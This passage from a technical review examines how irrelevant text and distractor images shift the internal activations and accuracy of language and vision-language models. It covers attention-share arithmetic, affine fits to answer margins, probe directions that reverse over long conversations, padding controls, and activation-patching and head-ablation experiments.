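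Savietto and colleagues found that a direction in activation space can detect a colour accurately but have little effect on the colour a model reports. They trained decoders that detected colours in the visual tokens with more than 99 percent accuracy, then used the decoders' weights as directions. In each token, they replaced the component along the direction for an object's real colour with an equal component along the direction for another colour, and asked the model what colour the object was. Qwen and Gemma reported the new colour only 3.7 percent of the time, and InternVL 61 percent. When the researchers used concept vectors as the directions instead, the three models reported the new colour 85 to 96 percent of the time.

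A decoder's weights can separate the colours without pointing in the direction in which colour moves the activations. The concept vectors evidently lie closer to the directions that the language model uses. But replacing one colour with another doesn't reduce the overlap between a target and its distractors, so it can't show that overlap causes the search errors. Blocking the route by which distractors reach the text tokens tests more directly whether distractors do harm there.

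## How does irrelevant text move a language model's activations?

An irrelevant sentence can change the activations of a question's tokens only through attention. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads that run in parallel. The arithmetic of a single head is simple enough that we can predict how a distractor changes its output, and the predicted change is affine.

### Shrinkage and shift in one attention head

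A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to get a score for each. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to get weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

Let o be the output for the original prompt. Let Z be the sum of e^score over the original tokens, and let Z′ be the same sum over some added distractor tokens. If the queries, keys and values of the original tokens stay fixed, then

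s = Z′ / (Z + Z′)

new output = (1 − s)o + sd

where s is the share of the attention that the distractor takes and d is the distractor tokens' own weighted average. The formula is exact, because the added tokens only enlarge the total that the head divides by. Every original weight therefore falls by the same factor, 1 − s.

With s = 0.2, o = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), the output moves to (0.8, 0.2). The first activation shrinks by a fifth because the original tokens lose a fifth of the attention, and the second comes from the distractor. The first activation would shrink even if the distractor's values were all zero.

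The share of attention a distractor takes depends on both its length and how well it matches the query. If the original prompt has one important token with a score of 6, then 100 distractor tokens with a score of 0 take 20 percent of the attention, as would a single distractor token with a score of 4.6.

### Why the rule becomes inexact

Both s and d depend on the query, so they can differ between questions. In this example, d is (0, 1) throughout and only the share s differs. If both were the same for every question, the distractor would move every output the same fraction of the way towards one point.

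| Question | Clean output | 20% share for every question | Different shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 10%: (0.9, 0.1) |
| B | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.2) | 20%: (1.6, 0.2) |
| C | (3, 0) | (2.4, 0.2) | 50%: (1.5, 0.5) |

The three points stay on a line and keep their order if the shares are equal. Otherwise they no longer lie on a line, so no affine map can describe the change, even though each output obeys the formula exactly.

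In a whole layer, the heads give different shares of attention to the distractor, so some parts of the output shrink more than others. The model then adds the heads' outputs to the token's existing activation vector, which does not shrink.

The assumption of fixed queries, keys and values holds best in the first layer. If the distractor comes before the question, the first layer changes the activations of the question's tokens, so the second layer computes different queries, keys and values from them. If the distractor comes after the question, the question's tokens can't attend to it, so their activations stay the same in every layer. The activations of the prompt's last token still change, and its greater distance from the question can change the attention scores. Between attention operations, each layer applies nonlinear functions, which can distort a common shift much as a rectifier does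 in an image network.

The formula still helps show what to measure. In the heads that Kukreja and colleagues traced, for instance, the correct answer lost support mainly because the original tokens contributed less, not because the distractor's contribution opposed it.

### A yes-or-no preference that changes almost affinely

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, derive the same formula for one head and test whether something like it holds for a model's final answer. They gave vision-language models a picture and a yes-or-no question, with or without a random passage from Wikipedia. For each question, they computed a margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes". They then fitted

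margin with the passage ≈ a × clean margin + b

For two models on four benchmarks, the slope a was between 0.48 and 0.62, and b was between −0.92 and −1.61, so the passages weakened the models' preferences and pushed them towards "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on a test of whether objects are present, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A clean margin of 3 becomes 0.6, which is still a "yes", but a margin of 1 becomes −0.5, which is a "no". Any "yes" with a clean margin below 1.9 flips in this way. As the rule predicts, most of the answers that changed were ones the model had been nearly undecided about.

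The fits explained 74 to 90 percent of the variance in the new margins. We used the paper's slopes and correlations to score the fits against a stricter baseline that uses only the mean shift. The scores range from about 0.6 to 0.9, so allowing for shrinkage improves the prediction a lot. The slopes and correlations also imply that the spread of the margins fell by 30 to 45 percent.

The result is good evidence for shrinkage and a shift in the output, but weaker evidence that the attention formula is the reason. The margin depends on many heads in many layers, so a slope of 0.55 doesn't mean that the passage took 45 percent of the attention. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern that the formula doesn't easily explain. When they introduced the same passage as a caption "possibly related to the image", the slope fell but b stayed about the same. In the formula, a distractor that takes more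 attention should both shrink the original contribution and add a larger contribution of its own. The slope could fall without a change in b only if the new introduction also changed the answer that the passage favours.

The introduction had a large effect on some models. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4 percent of its answers when the passage appeared without the introduction and 42 percent with it. The main trend held when the passages were shuffled, which suggests that the text doesn't need to be coherent to have an effect.

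A margin is a single number, so we can learn little about the rest of the activation vector from an affine fit to the margin. The vector could scatter in thousands of other directions without affecting the fit.

### How different prompts move the same words

Hu and colleagues computed word displacements that describe whole activation vectors. They used 23 language models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, and compared a neutral prompt with five prompts that each drew attention to one aspect of a word, such as its category or typical situations.

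In every model, the displacements had a common part, but no single direction dominated their variance (the leading one explained at most 15 percent). The differences between words were partly systematic, as correlations in four of the models showed:

- Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, relative to the length of their clean vectors. The rank correlation was between −0.22 and −0.32.
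- Concrete words moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Concreteness had no consistent relation to how far a word moved.

These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in the ranks, so most of the variation between words remains unexplained.

The attention formula suggests why there would be both a part common to all words and a part specific to each. In a given prompt, the tokens before the word are the same for every word, and since they can't attend to the word, their keys and values are also the same. Each word has its own query, so it weights those values differently. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

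They did test whether displacements in one model help to predict those in another. For example, they predicted how a held-out word moved in Llama 3.1 by averaging the displacements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved in a similar direction to the held-out word in Qwen2.5. After they subtracted the average displacement, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction, while predictions with shuffled weights did not. This shows that the word-specific part isn't just noise. But the method uses the held-out word's movement in Qwen2.5, so the result doesn't show that a word's clean position predicts its movement, which is what an affine fit requires.

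These results are only indirect evidence about distraction, because the prompts are instructions about how to think of the word, and a good model should respond to them. Irrelevant text might produce smaller displacements or more uniform ones. The prompts differ in wording and length as well as meaning, so part of the average displacement could come from grammar. A more direct experiment would keep the neutral prompt and put unrelated sentences before it.

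### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A displacement matters most when it changes a decoder's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes using a linear decoder trained to separate true answers from false ones. They trained it on activations recorded from Gemma 3 27B as the model processed "Yes" or "No" after a yes-or-no question. The decoder's weights define a "factuality" direction.

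In their first test, they told the model that today is "opposite day" and then gave it two examples of wrong answers. This was enough to make the decoder score false answers higher than true ones. The decoder might have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new one that had to work both with and without the "opposite day" instruction.

The researchers used the new decoder on two long conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Another system had produced the chatbot's side of both conversations, which the researchers inserted into Gemma's prompt. For each question, they subtracted the decoder's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. This difference became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation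 but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's own accuracy changed similarly.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

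A common shift or uniform shrinkage can't produce such a reversal, so the conversation must move the true and false answers in different ways. Suppose a true answer scores 2 and a false one scores −2. Shifting both by −3 gives −1 and −5, so the true answer still scores higher by 4. Halving both scores reduces the difference to 2, but the true answer still scores higher.

The conversation is irrelevant to the science questions, so the preserved difference between their answers is the most direct evidence about distractors. It suggests that long irrelevant conversations do little to this particular distinction. But the difference is unaffected by any shift that moves both answers equally, and after the consciousness conversation all answers moved somewhat towards the "false" side. A decoder with a fixed threshold could therefore make mistakes even when the difference is preserved. The result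 also depends on the decoder. Another method, which finds a direction without using labels, often did worse than chance on the general questions after a conversation.

The reversals seem to depend on the role the model plays. When two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model that becomes conscious and one about a civilisation inside the sun, had a much weaker effect on questions about their own topics. The reversals also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

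These findings complicate steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues found a vector, at the token just before the answer, that made the model more likely to say "yes" when there was no preceding conversation. Adding the same vector after the chakras conversation made the model more likely to say "no". The vector worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so a vector that works in one long context may not work in another. The steering vector came from a different token position than the factuality direction, so this experiment doesn't show whether the reversed direction caused the model's wrong answers.

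### Straighter and more curved trajectories

The measurements so far compare one token position across prompts. We can also follow the activation vectors from token to token within a single prompt, as a path through the activation space. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path turns. If xₖ is the activation vector of token k in some layer and vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ is the step to the next token, then

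curvature at step k = angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁

The angle between successive steps is 0 degrees on a straight line. If the activation vectors of successive tokens were unrelated, it would be about 120 degrees, because a step away from the centre tends to be followed by a step back towards it. The researchers averaged the angle over a sequence and defined straightening as the average in the first layer minus the average in a later one. One hypothesis is that straight paths make the next token easier to predict, because a model could extend the line.

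In Gemma 2 27B, the activation paths of ordinary passages became straighter in the middle layers, while those of passages with shuffled words straightened much less. For a more controlled test, the researchers placed 36 common words on a hidden 6-by-6 grid and generated long sequences by stepping at random between neighbouring words. The model predicted valid next steps better as it saw more of the sequence. New five-word test sequences also followed straighter paths after a long context than after a short one, by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

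Straightening and prediction scores both rose with context length across the five lengths tested. The correlation between them was 0.87 or 0.99, depending on how the researchers scored the predictions. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because each correlation is based on only five averages per measure and both measures increase with length.

The pattern didn't extend to prompts made up of solved examples, such as a list of countries and their capitals. With more examples, the path became straighter over the repeated formatting between question and answer but didn't change consistently over the answers. In a riddle task, the path over the answer became less straight after eight examples. So the path seems to straighten when the model continues a predictable sequence, but straightening isn't a general sign that the model is using its context well.

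Hosseini and colleagues did not add irrelevant text, and their curvature measure would miss some of its effects. Curvature depends on angles, which would stay the same if a distractor shifted every token's activations by the same vector or shrank them all towards one point by the same proportion. A rise in curvature after an irrelevant sentence would therefore indicate that the sentence had moved neighbouring tokens' activations differently, but not whether the model had lost any information.

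### How much accuracy does irrelevant text cost?

These geometric studies mostly use text related to the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of seven reasoning models, all released in 2025, after adding text that should not help. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The 11 datasets covered questions about documents, mathematics and science problems, tests of values and bias, and tasks that require tools.

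The researchers added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative". A language model wrote the hard negatives to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives the mean of the 11 scores for three of the models.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
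| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

The paper reports larger losses, up to 80 percent, because it uses the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. For the smallest DeepSeek model, hard negatives lowered the harmonic mean by 81 percent but lowered the ordinary average by only 45 percent. Much of the difference comes from one tool-use test, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

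The paper also exaggerates the effect of random text in one place. It reports that random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a social bias test from 94.0 to 60.5, but its results list 60.5 for hard negatives and 90.0 for a random document.

Distractors seem to do more harm when they resemble the question. Lee and colleagues sorted distractors into five groups by their similarity to the question, using vectors that represent the meaning of a text. From the least similar group to the most similar, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models were not simply responding to the amount of text. The effect of similarity fits the attention formula, in which a distractor that matches the query better gets a larger share of the attention. However, the groups mixed all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar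 ones were probably mainly hard negatives, which differ from random text in more than similarity. A cleaner test would vary similarity within one kind.

The researchers also examined attention directly, in a smaller Qwen model that solved simple arithmetic problems containing irrelevant statistics. The model attended more to the irrelevant text when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Attention to the distractor could have caused the mistakes, but a model that is already failing to solve a problem may also spread its attention more widely.

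### Irrelevant text against neutral padding

Lee and colleagues had no neutral control, so their results can't separate the effect of the added text's content from the effect of its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) kept the length fixed and changed only the content. Each prompt contained one sentence of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for that code. The rest was either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements in the same format as the evidence, which gave codes for other things or a different code for the river.

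Liu also tested a condition that hid the neutral text from attention but kept the evidence at its original distance from the question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32,000 tokens. The first column, for which the neutral text was random numbers, gives the median probability of the correct code as a percentage of its probability in a short prompt.

| Surrounding text | Probability of the correct code | Accuracy |
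|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.6% | 96–99% |
| Neutral, hidden from attention | 30% | 48–54% |
| Statements in the same format | 0.9% | 11–21% (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Neutral text did almost no harm, even at this length. The hidden text did more harm than the same text left visible, even though the model couldn't attend to it. Liu suggests that hiding text creates long gaps between positions, unlike any the model encountered in training. Hiding tokens is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of length alone.

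The drop in accuracy in the last row came mostly from contradictions. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without a rival code for the same object, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent in all five models. With at least one rival code, it was 25 to 52 percent. A statement that gives the river another code is not strictly a distractor, because it offers a rival answer. The statements about other objects are distractors, and they had little effect on accuracy even though they had the same format as the evidence. It is unknown whether this holds for longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

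Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. When the surrounding statements had the same format as the evidence, this attention fell from 51–77 percent, depending on the model, to 17–31 percent. Losses in the correct code's probability grew faster than the losses in attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability hardly changed until attention fell to about 35 percent, then dropped steeply. So a moderate reduction in the evidence's contribution can be harmless, while a slightly larger one causes errors.

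Attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss, while prompt length explained at most 8 percent. But attention explained only 2 to 10 percent in prompts without contradictions, which were the ones with truly irrelevant text, so the attention result applies mainly to rival answers. Liu did not intervene on attention and tested only small models, with at most 3 billion parameters.

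Two other studies used padding to separate the effect of length from that of content. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) lengthened multiple-choice prompts to between about 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with Korean prose, translated English text or meaningless symbols. Accuracy trends were mostly stable, although English padding affected some models. This suggests that long lists of options are hard because the options are easy to confuse. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how models recall which items in a prompt belong together by copying activations from one prompt into another and observing how the answer changed. Adding more items changed the results, but adding sentences that mentioned no items had little effect.

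Padding with no competing content can still lower a model's accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Liu found that about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0 percent. Blank space may have this effect because long runs of it are rare in ordinary text. An experiment with only one kind of padding could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of a distractor's effect comes from its content.

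## Do these geometric changes cause the errors that distractors cause?

A distractor can move a network's activations and lower its accuracy without the movement causing the errors, so even a strong correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. To test this, researchers have to edit the activations, or the connections that produce them, and see whether the network's answers change.

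### Why a measured change need not matter

Suppose a layer has two units, and the rest of the network outputs "yes" if the first activation is above 1 and "no" otherwise. A distractor moves the activation vector from (2, 0) to (0.5, 4), which changes the output to "no".

| Edit to the distracted vector | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 4) | no |
| Restore the second activation | (0.5, 0) | no |
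| Restore the first activation | (2, 4) | yes |

The second unit accounts for 88 percent of the squared displacement but has no effect on later layers. If stronger distractors always move both units further, the second unit's movement will also predict the errors, even though it doesn't contribute to them. Similarly, subspace alignment correlates with flanker errors but may not contribute to them.

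A convincing experiment would edit in both directions. Undoing the change while the distractor is still present should restore the correct answer, and imposing the change on a clean input should produce the error. Almost any large edit changes some answers, so each edit needs a control of the same size. This could be a random direction of the same length, or the same number of attention heads in the same layers. Researchers usually score the first kind of edit by

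recovery = (E − D) / (C − D)

where C is the accuracy on clean inputs, D is the accuracy with the distractor, and E is the accuracy with both the distractor and the edit. If a distractor lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 percent and an edit raises it to 75, the recovery is 50 percent. If a control edit raised it to 72, most of that recovery would have nothing to do with the specific change.

To test whether one geometric change causes errors, researchers have to reverse only that change. If they replace the whole activation vector with the one produced without the distractor, they undo the shift, shrinkage, rotation and scatter at once, so they can't tell which of them caused the errors. To test a common shift, they would subtract only the mean shift and leave the rest of each displacement in place.

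### Padding moves activations too

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, edited activations in this way, but studied prompts that improve a model's performance. Gemma 2 2B had to label online comments with any of five kinds of abuse, such as threats and insults. The researchers compared its activations under a basic instruction with those under three improved contexts: an instruction rewritten automatically by GEPA, learned vectors added to the input (prompt tuning), and learned keys and values supplied to every attention layer (prefix tuning). As a control, they lengthened the prompt with padding, which was the only one of the four changes that lowered the model's score and so acted as a distractor.

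| Context | Common share of movement, layer 6 | Common share, layer 18 | Centred cosine with the original, layer 18 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | higher |
| Prompt tuning | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.47 | higher |
| Prefix tuning | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.16 | higher |
| Padding | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 | lower |

The common share is the part of the squared movement that the mean shift accounts for. In layer 6, padding moved the activations for 1,000 comments almost identically, so the common share was high. The helpful contexts did the same, so a high common share doesn't distinguish contexts that help from those that harm.

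The researchers subtracted each condition's average activation vector before computing the cosines. Padding changed the remaining arrangement of the points least, yet it was the only context that did harm. The researchers conclude that padding reproduces the geometric signatures of useful prompts. This describes the mean shifts better than the cosines, which differ a lot.

The experiment also shows that a clean-trained decoder can fail when the network itself improves. A decoder trained under the basic instruction scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under that instruction, but between 0.16 and 0.73 under the improved contexts, where a score of 1 means that every set of labels was right. Retraining the decoder raised its score to at least 0.74. A failing decoder in a distractor study therefore does not by itself show that the network's own later layers fail to read the information.

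### Adding a shift or an affine change

Aleksandrov and colleagues then tried to reproduce the improvements by editing the activations under the basic instruction. Adding prefix tuning's mean shift at the last prompt token recovered 1.9 percent of its improvement, the same as adding a random vector of equal length. For GEPA, the mean shift recovered 2.3 percent and the random vector 2.4 percent, but these figures are very imprecise because GEPA's improvement was small.

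These edits were probably too small to rule out the mean shift as a cause of the errors. The largest edit was a fifth as long as the activation vector. In layer 18, the average cosine between the original and prefix-tuned vectors was 0.497 before centring, which implies that the mean shift was at least about 0.7 times as long as the original vector. The largest edit was therefore less than a third as long as the real shift at that layer.

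Other tests provide better evidence. Adding the full mean shift in the last layer lowered the score below that of the basic instruction in all six cases tested. The researchers also trained a constant correction for the last layer and an affine map, which computes a different correction for each activation vector. They applied both at every generated token in that layer. The basic instruction scored 0.617 on the same 3,000 new comments.

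| Improved context | Score with a constant correction | Score with an affine map | Score with the context itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.678 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.604 | 0.759 | 0.777 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.543 | 0.765 | 0.805 |

The affine map recovered 89 percent of prompt tuning's improvement and 79 percent of prefix tuning's, while a constant shift recovered neither. The map did much worse when its input-dependent part was limited to one direction, which suggests that the useful change involves many directions.

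This comes close to the affine test that is missing for image networks, but the map may not work the way the improved contexts do. A decoder could already read the labels from the original layer-18 activations with a score of 0.79, well above the model's own 0.617, so the map could have learned to find those labels and write them where the output layer would use them. Aleksandrov and colleagues accept this possibility. They also did not use the map or the mean shift to undo the effect of padding, so these edits don't show what makes distractors harmful.

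### Swapping clean activations into a distracted run

Kukreja and colleagues edited activations while irrelevant text was in the prompt. They first cancelled the outputs of early feed-forward layers (the nonlinear operations between attention layers) at the question's subject, such as "Germany". This lowered the logit of the correct answer by 3.1 to 5.5 without the irrelevant text and by 3.1 to 4.6 with it. The correct answer evidently depends on these outputs in both cases, so the result doesn't show that distractors cause errors by changing them.

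Next, they replaced the attention outputs at the prompt's last position, throughout the middle third of the layers, with those from a run without the irrelevant text. The table shows how much the irrelevant text changed the correct answer's logit with and without this edit. We calculated the values with the edit from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Short text | Short text, edited | Long text | Long text, edited |
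|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.57 | −1.88 | −0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.30 | −1.57 | −0.63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.05 | −1.23 | −0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.22 | −1.72 | −0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | −0.48 | −0.51 |

The paper reports that the edit recovered 41 to 90 percent of the loss across the models, but Qwen doesn't fit this summary. Short irrelevant text raised Qwen's logit, and the edit removed most of that gain. With long text, the edit had no clear effect. When the added text contained the answer, the edit also removed 33 to 87 percent of the benefit, so it seems to reduce the influence of context in general.

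A narrower edit restored the clean outputs of only the 20 heads that best combined attention to the irrelevant text with reduced support for the correct answer. With long text, this moved the logit 22 to 74 percent of the way back to its clean value. Control sets of 20 heads, matched for layer, attention or a similar score, moved it by at most 14 percent. When the distracted and clean outputs were mixed, the logit recovered more as the clean share rose. These heads therefore contribute to the lower logit, but replacing their whole outputs doesn't show which part of the change matters.

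The most successful edit is the least informative about geometry. Each time the model generated a token, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the entire activation vector at the last position with the vector from a run without the distractor. On four tasks involving arithmetic, multi-document questions and medical questions, this recovered an average of 97.6 percent of the lost accuracy. But they made the swap just before the last two layers, after the clean run had done nearly all the computation for that token, so high recovery was almost inevitable whichever geometric change had caused the errors.

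### Cutting the path from distractor to text

Huynh and colleagues also blocked the connections through which distractors act, using Qwen2.5-VL with five distractor images. They used 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without the distractors, and 4,118 that it answered correctly both with and without them. They rotated the answer options so that the correct one appeared once in each position, and counted a question as answered correctly only if the model was right every time. The table shows the effect of blocking attention in layers 9 to 17 of 28.

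| Blocked connection | Failures recovered | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor images to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| Distractor images to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| Distractor images to the final token only | 3% | 2% |
| Everything before each image to that image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the distractor-to-text connections fixed about 1,090 answers and broke about 210. Recovery ranged from 44 to 54 percent across the five datasets. Isolating only the final token had a much smaller effect, which suggests that distractors do harm mainly by changing the question's tokens, which the final token then attends to. Kukreja's group similarly found that, in text, blocking the last position's attention to the irrelevant text in the middle layers raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17.

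The four edits block different numbers of connections, so they aren't perfect controls for one another. A closer control would replace the distractors with black images and block the same connections. This would show how many failures the blocking repairs when there is no distracting content.

Blocking the distractor-to-text connections in all 28 layers corrected 57 percent of the failures. The text could still receive information about the distractors indirectly, because a target image can attend to a distractor that comes before it. The extra length of the prompt may explain some of the remaining failures.

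Huynh and colleagues also trained the model on questions with distractors. Its accuracy on new questions with five distractors rose from 51.4 to 64.1 percent, and to 67.0 percent when training also penalised it for changing its answer when distractors appeared. In both trained versions, the question's tokens attended less to distractors in the middle layers, although neither training objective constrained attention. This agrees with the cutting experiment but isn't another causal test, because training changed other things too.

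Blocking selected heads can also reduce distractor errors in language models. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten heads per model from attending to the context when computing the next token, which recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average. For example, eight irrelevant paragraphs lowered Llama's accuracy from 68 to 18 percent, and blocking the heads raised it to 47 percent.

But blocking ten heads chosen the same way hardly helped with the completely unrelated text in the logit experiments. It raised the correct answer's logit in Llama by 0.009 with short text and 0.015 with long text, less than 1 percent of the drop. The difference may arise because the irrelevant paragraphs contain plausible rival answers and the unrelated text does not. If so, blocking heads may work mostly by weakening the rival answers rather than by restoring support for the correct one.

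### Do edits transfer to other facts?

An edit is more useful, and better evidence about the mechanism, if it works for distractors that researchers didn't use to find it. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, but it makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Such a sentence can also raise the correct answer's logit, as the one about Paris did for "Berlin". Zheng and Shi measured harm by the margin, the logit of "Beijing" minus the logit of "Tokyo".

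The researchers studied 19 types of relation, such as countries and capitals or objects and colours, grouped into four families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for the 80 attention heads (out of 1,024) whose removal best restored the margin. A recovery of 1 means removing the heads restored exactly as much margin as the distractor had taken away.

| Source of the removed heads | Average recovery |
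|---|---|
| Search over all relation types | 1.46 |
| Search on the tested type alone | 1.40 |
| Search over the tested type's family | 1.31 |
| The same family, excluding heads from the search over all types | 0.96 |
| Heads that the searches rarely selected | 0.08 |

Removing random heads had almost no effect or made the margin worse. On average, the sets for individual relation types shared 33 of their 80 heads with the set from all types, compared with about 6 expected by chance, so many of the same heads matter across relations. The relation type still matters somewhat, since each set worked best on its own type, less well on other types in the same family, and worst on other families.

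Recovery above 1 complicates the causal interpretation. It means the average margin was larger after removing these heads than it was without the distractor, so removing them did more than undo the distractor's effect. The margin can also grow because the score of "Tokyo" falls, even if the score of "Beijing" doesn't rise. Removing the shared set barely changed performance on separate prompts without distractors, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result for that set.

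A result that holds across relations may not hold across kinds of distractor. *Llama See, Llama Do* identified 36 heads in the same model that promote words from earlier in the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues found that none of these were among their top 20 heads for irrelevant text. By chance, the two sets would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap may not be unusual, but the sets are clearly different.

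### Undoing the shift and the shrinkage separately

Most of these edits remove a whole pathway or replace a whole output, so they also remove every geometric change that the distractor caused there. One experiment by Kukreja and colleagues comes closer to testing geometry. A single attention head's output is (1 − s)o + sd, where s is the distractor's share of the attention. Removing sd undoes the shift, and dividing the original tokens' contribution, (1 − s)o, by 1 − s undoes the shrinkage. The researchers made these edits in 20 heads per model, chosen much as before but excluding heads that retrieve useful evidence. The table shows how the edits changed the log-probability of the correct answer after long irrelevant text.

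| Model | Undo the shift | Undo the shrinkage | Undo both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

In GPT-2 XL, undoing both the shift and the shrinkage made the correct answer about 32 percent more likely, with each edit contributing roughly half of the gain. Blocking attention to the text in matched control heads gave a change of only +0.033. The effects were small in the other models, and in three of them undoing the shift made the correct answer slightly less likely. The shift and shrinkage inside these heads therefore seem to cause some of the harm in GPT-2 XL, but the result doesn't generalise well. The edits also leave the distractor's effects on the model's other heads in place, so they don't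 measure how much harm shift and shrinkage do overall.

None of the edits described here imposes a distractor's measured change on a clean input. The flanker networks would be suitable for this test, because training on the task produced networks that are equally accurate with and without flankers. Researchers could rotate the flankers' contribution towards the target's axis without changing its length, and compare the effect with that of an equally large rotation in another direction. If only the first rotation produced errors in favour of the flankers' direction, alignment with the target's axis would be a cause of interference in those networks. In language models, researchers would need to repeat such an edit in several contexts, since a steering vector's effect can reverse during a conversation.
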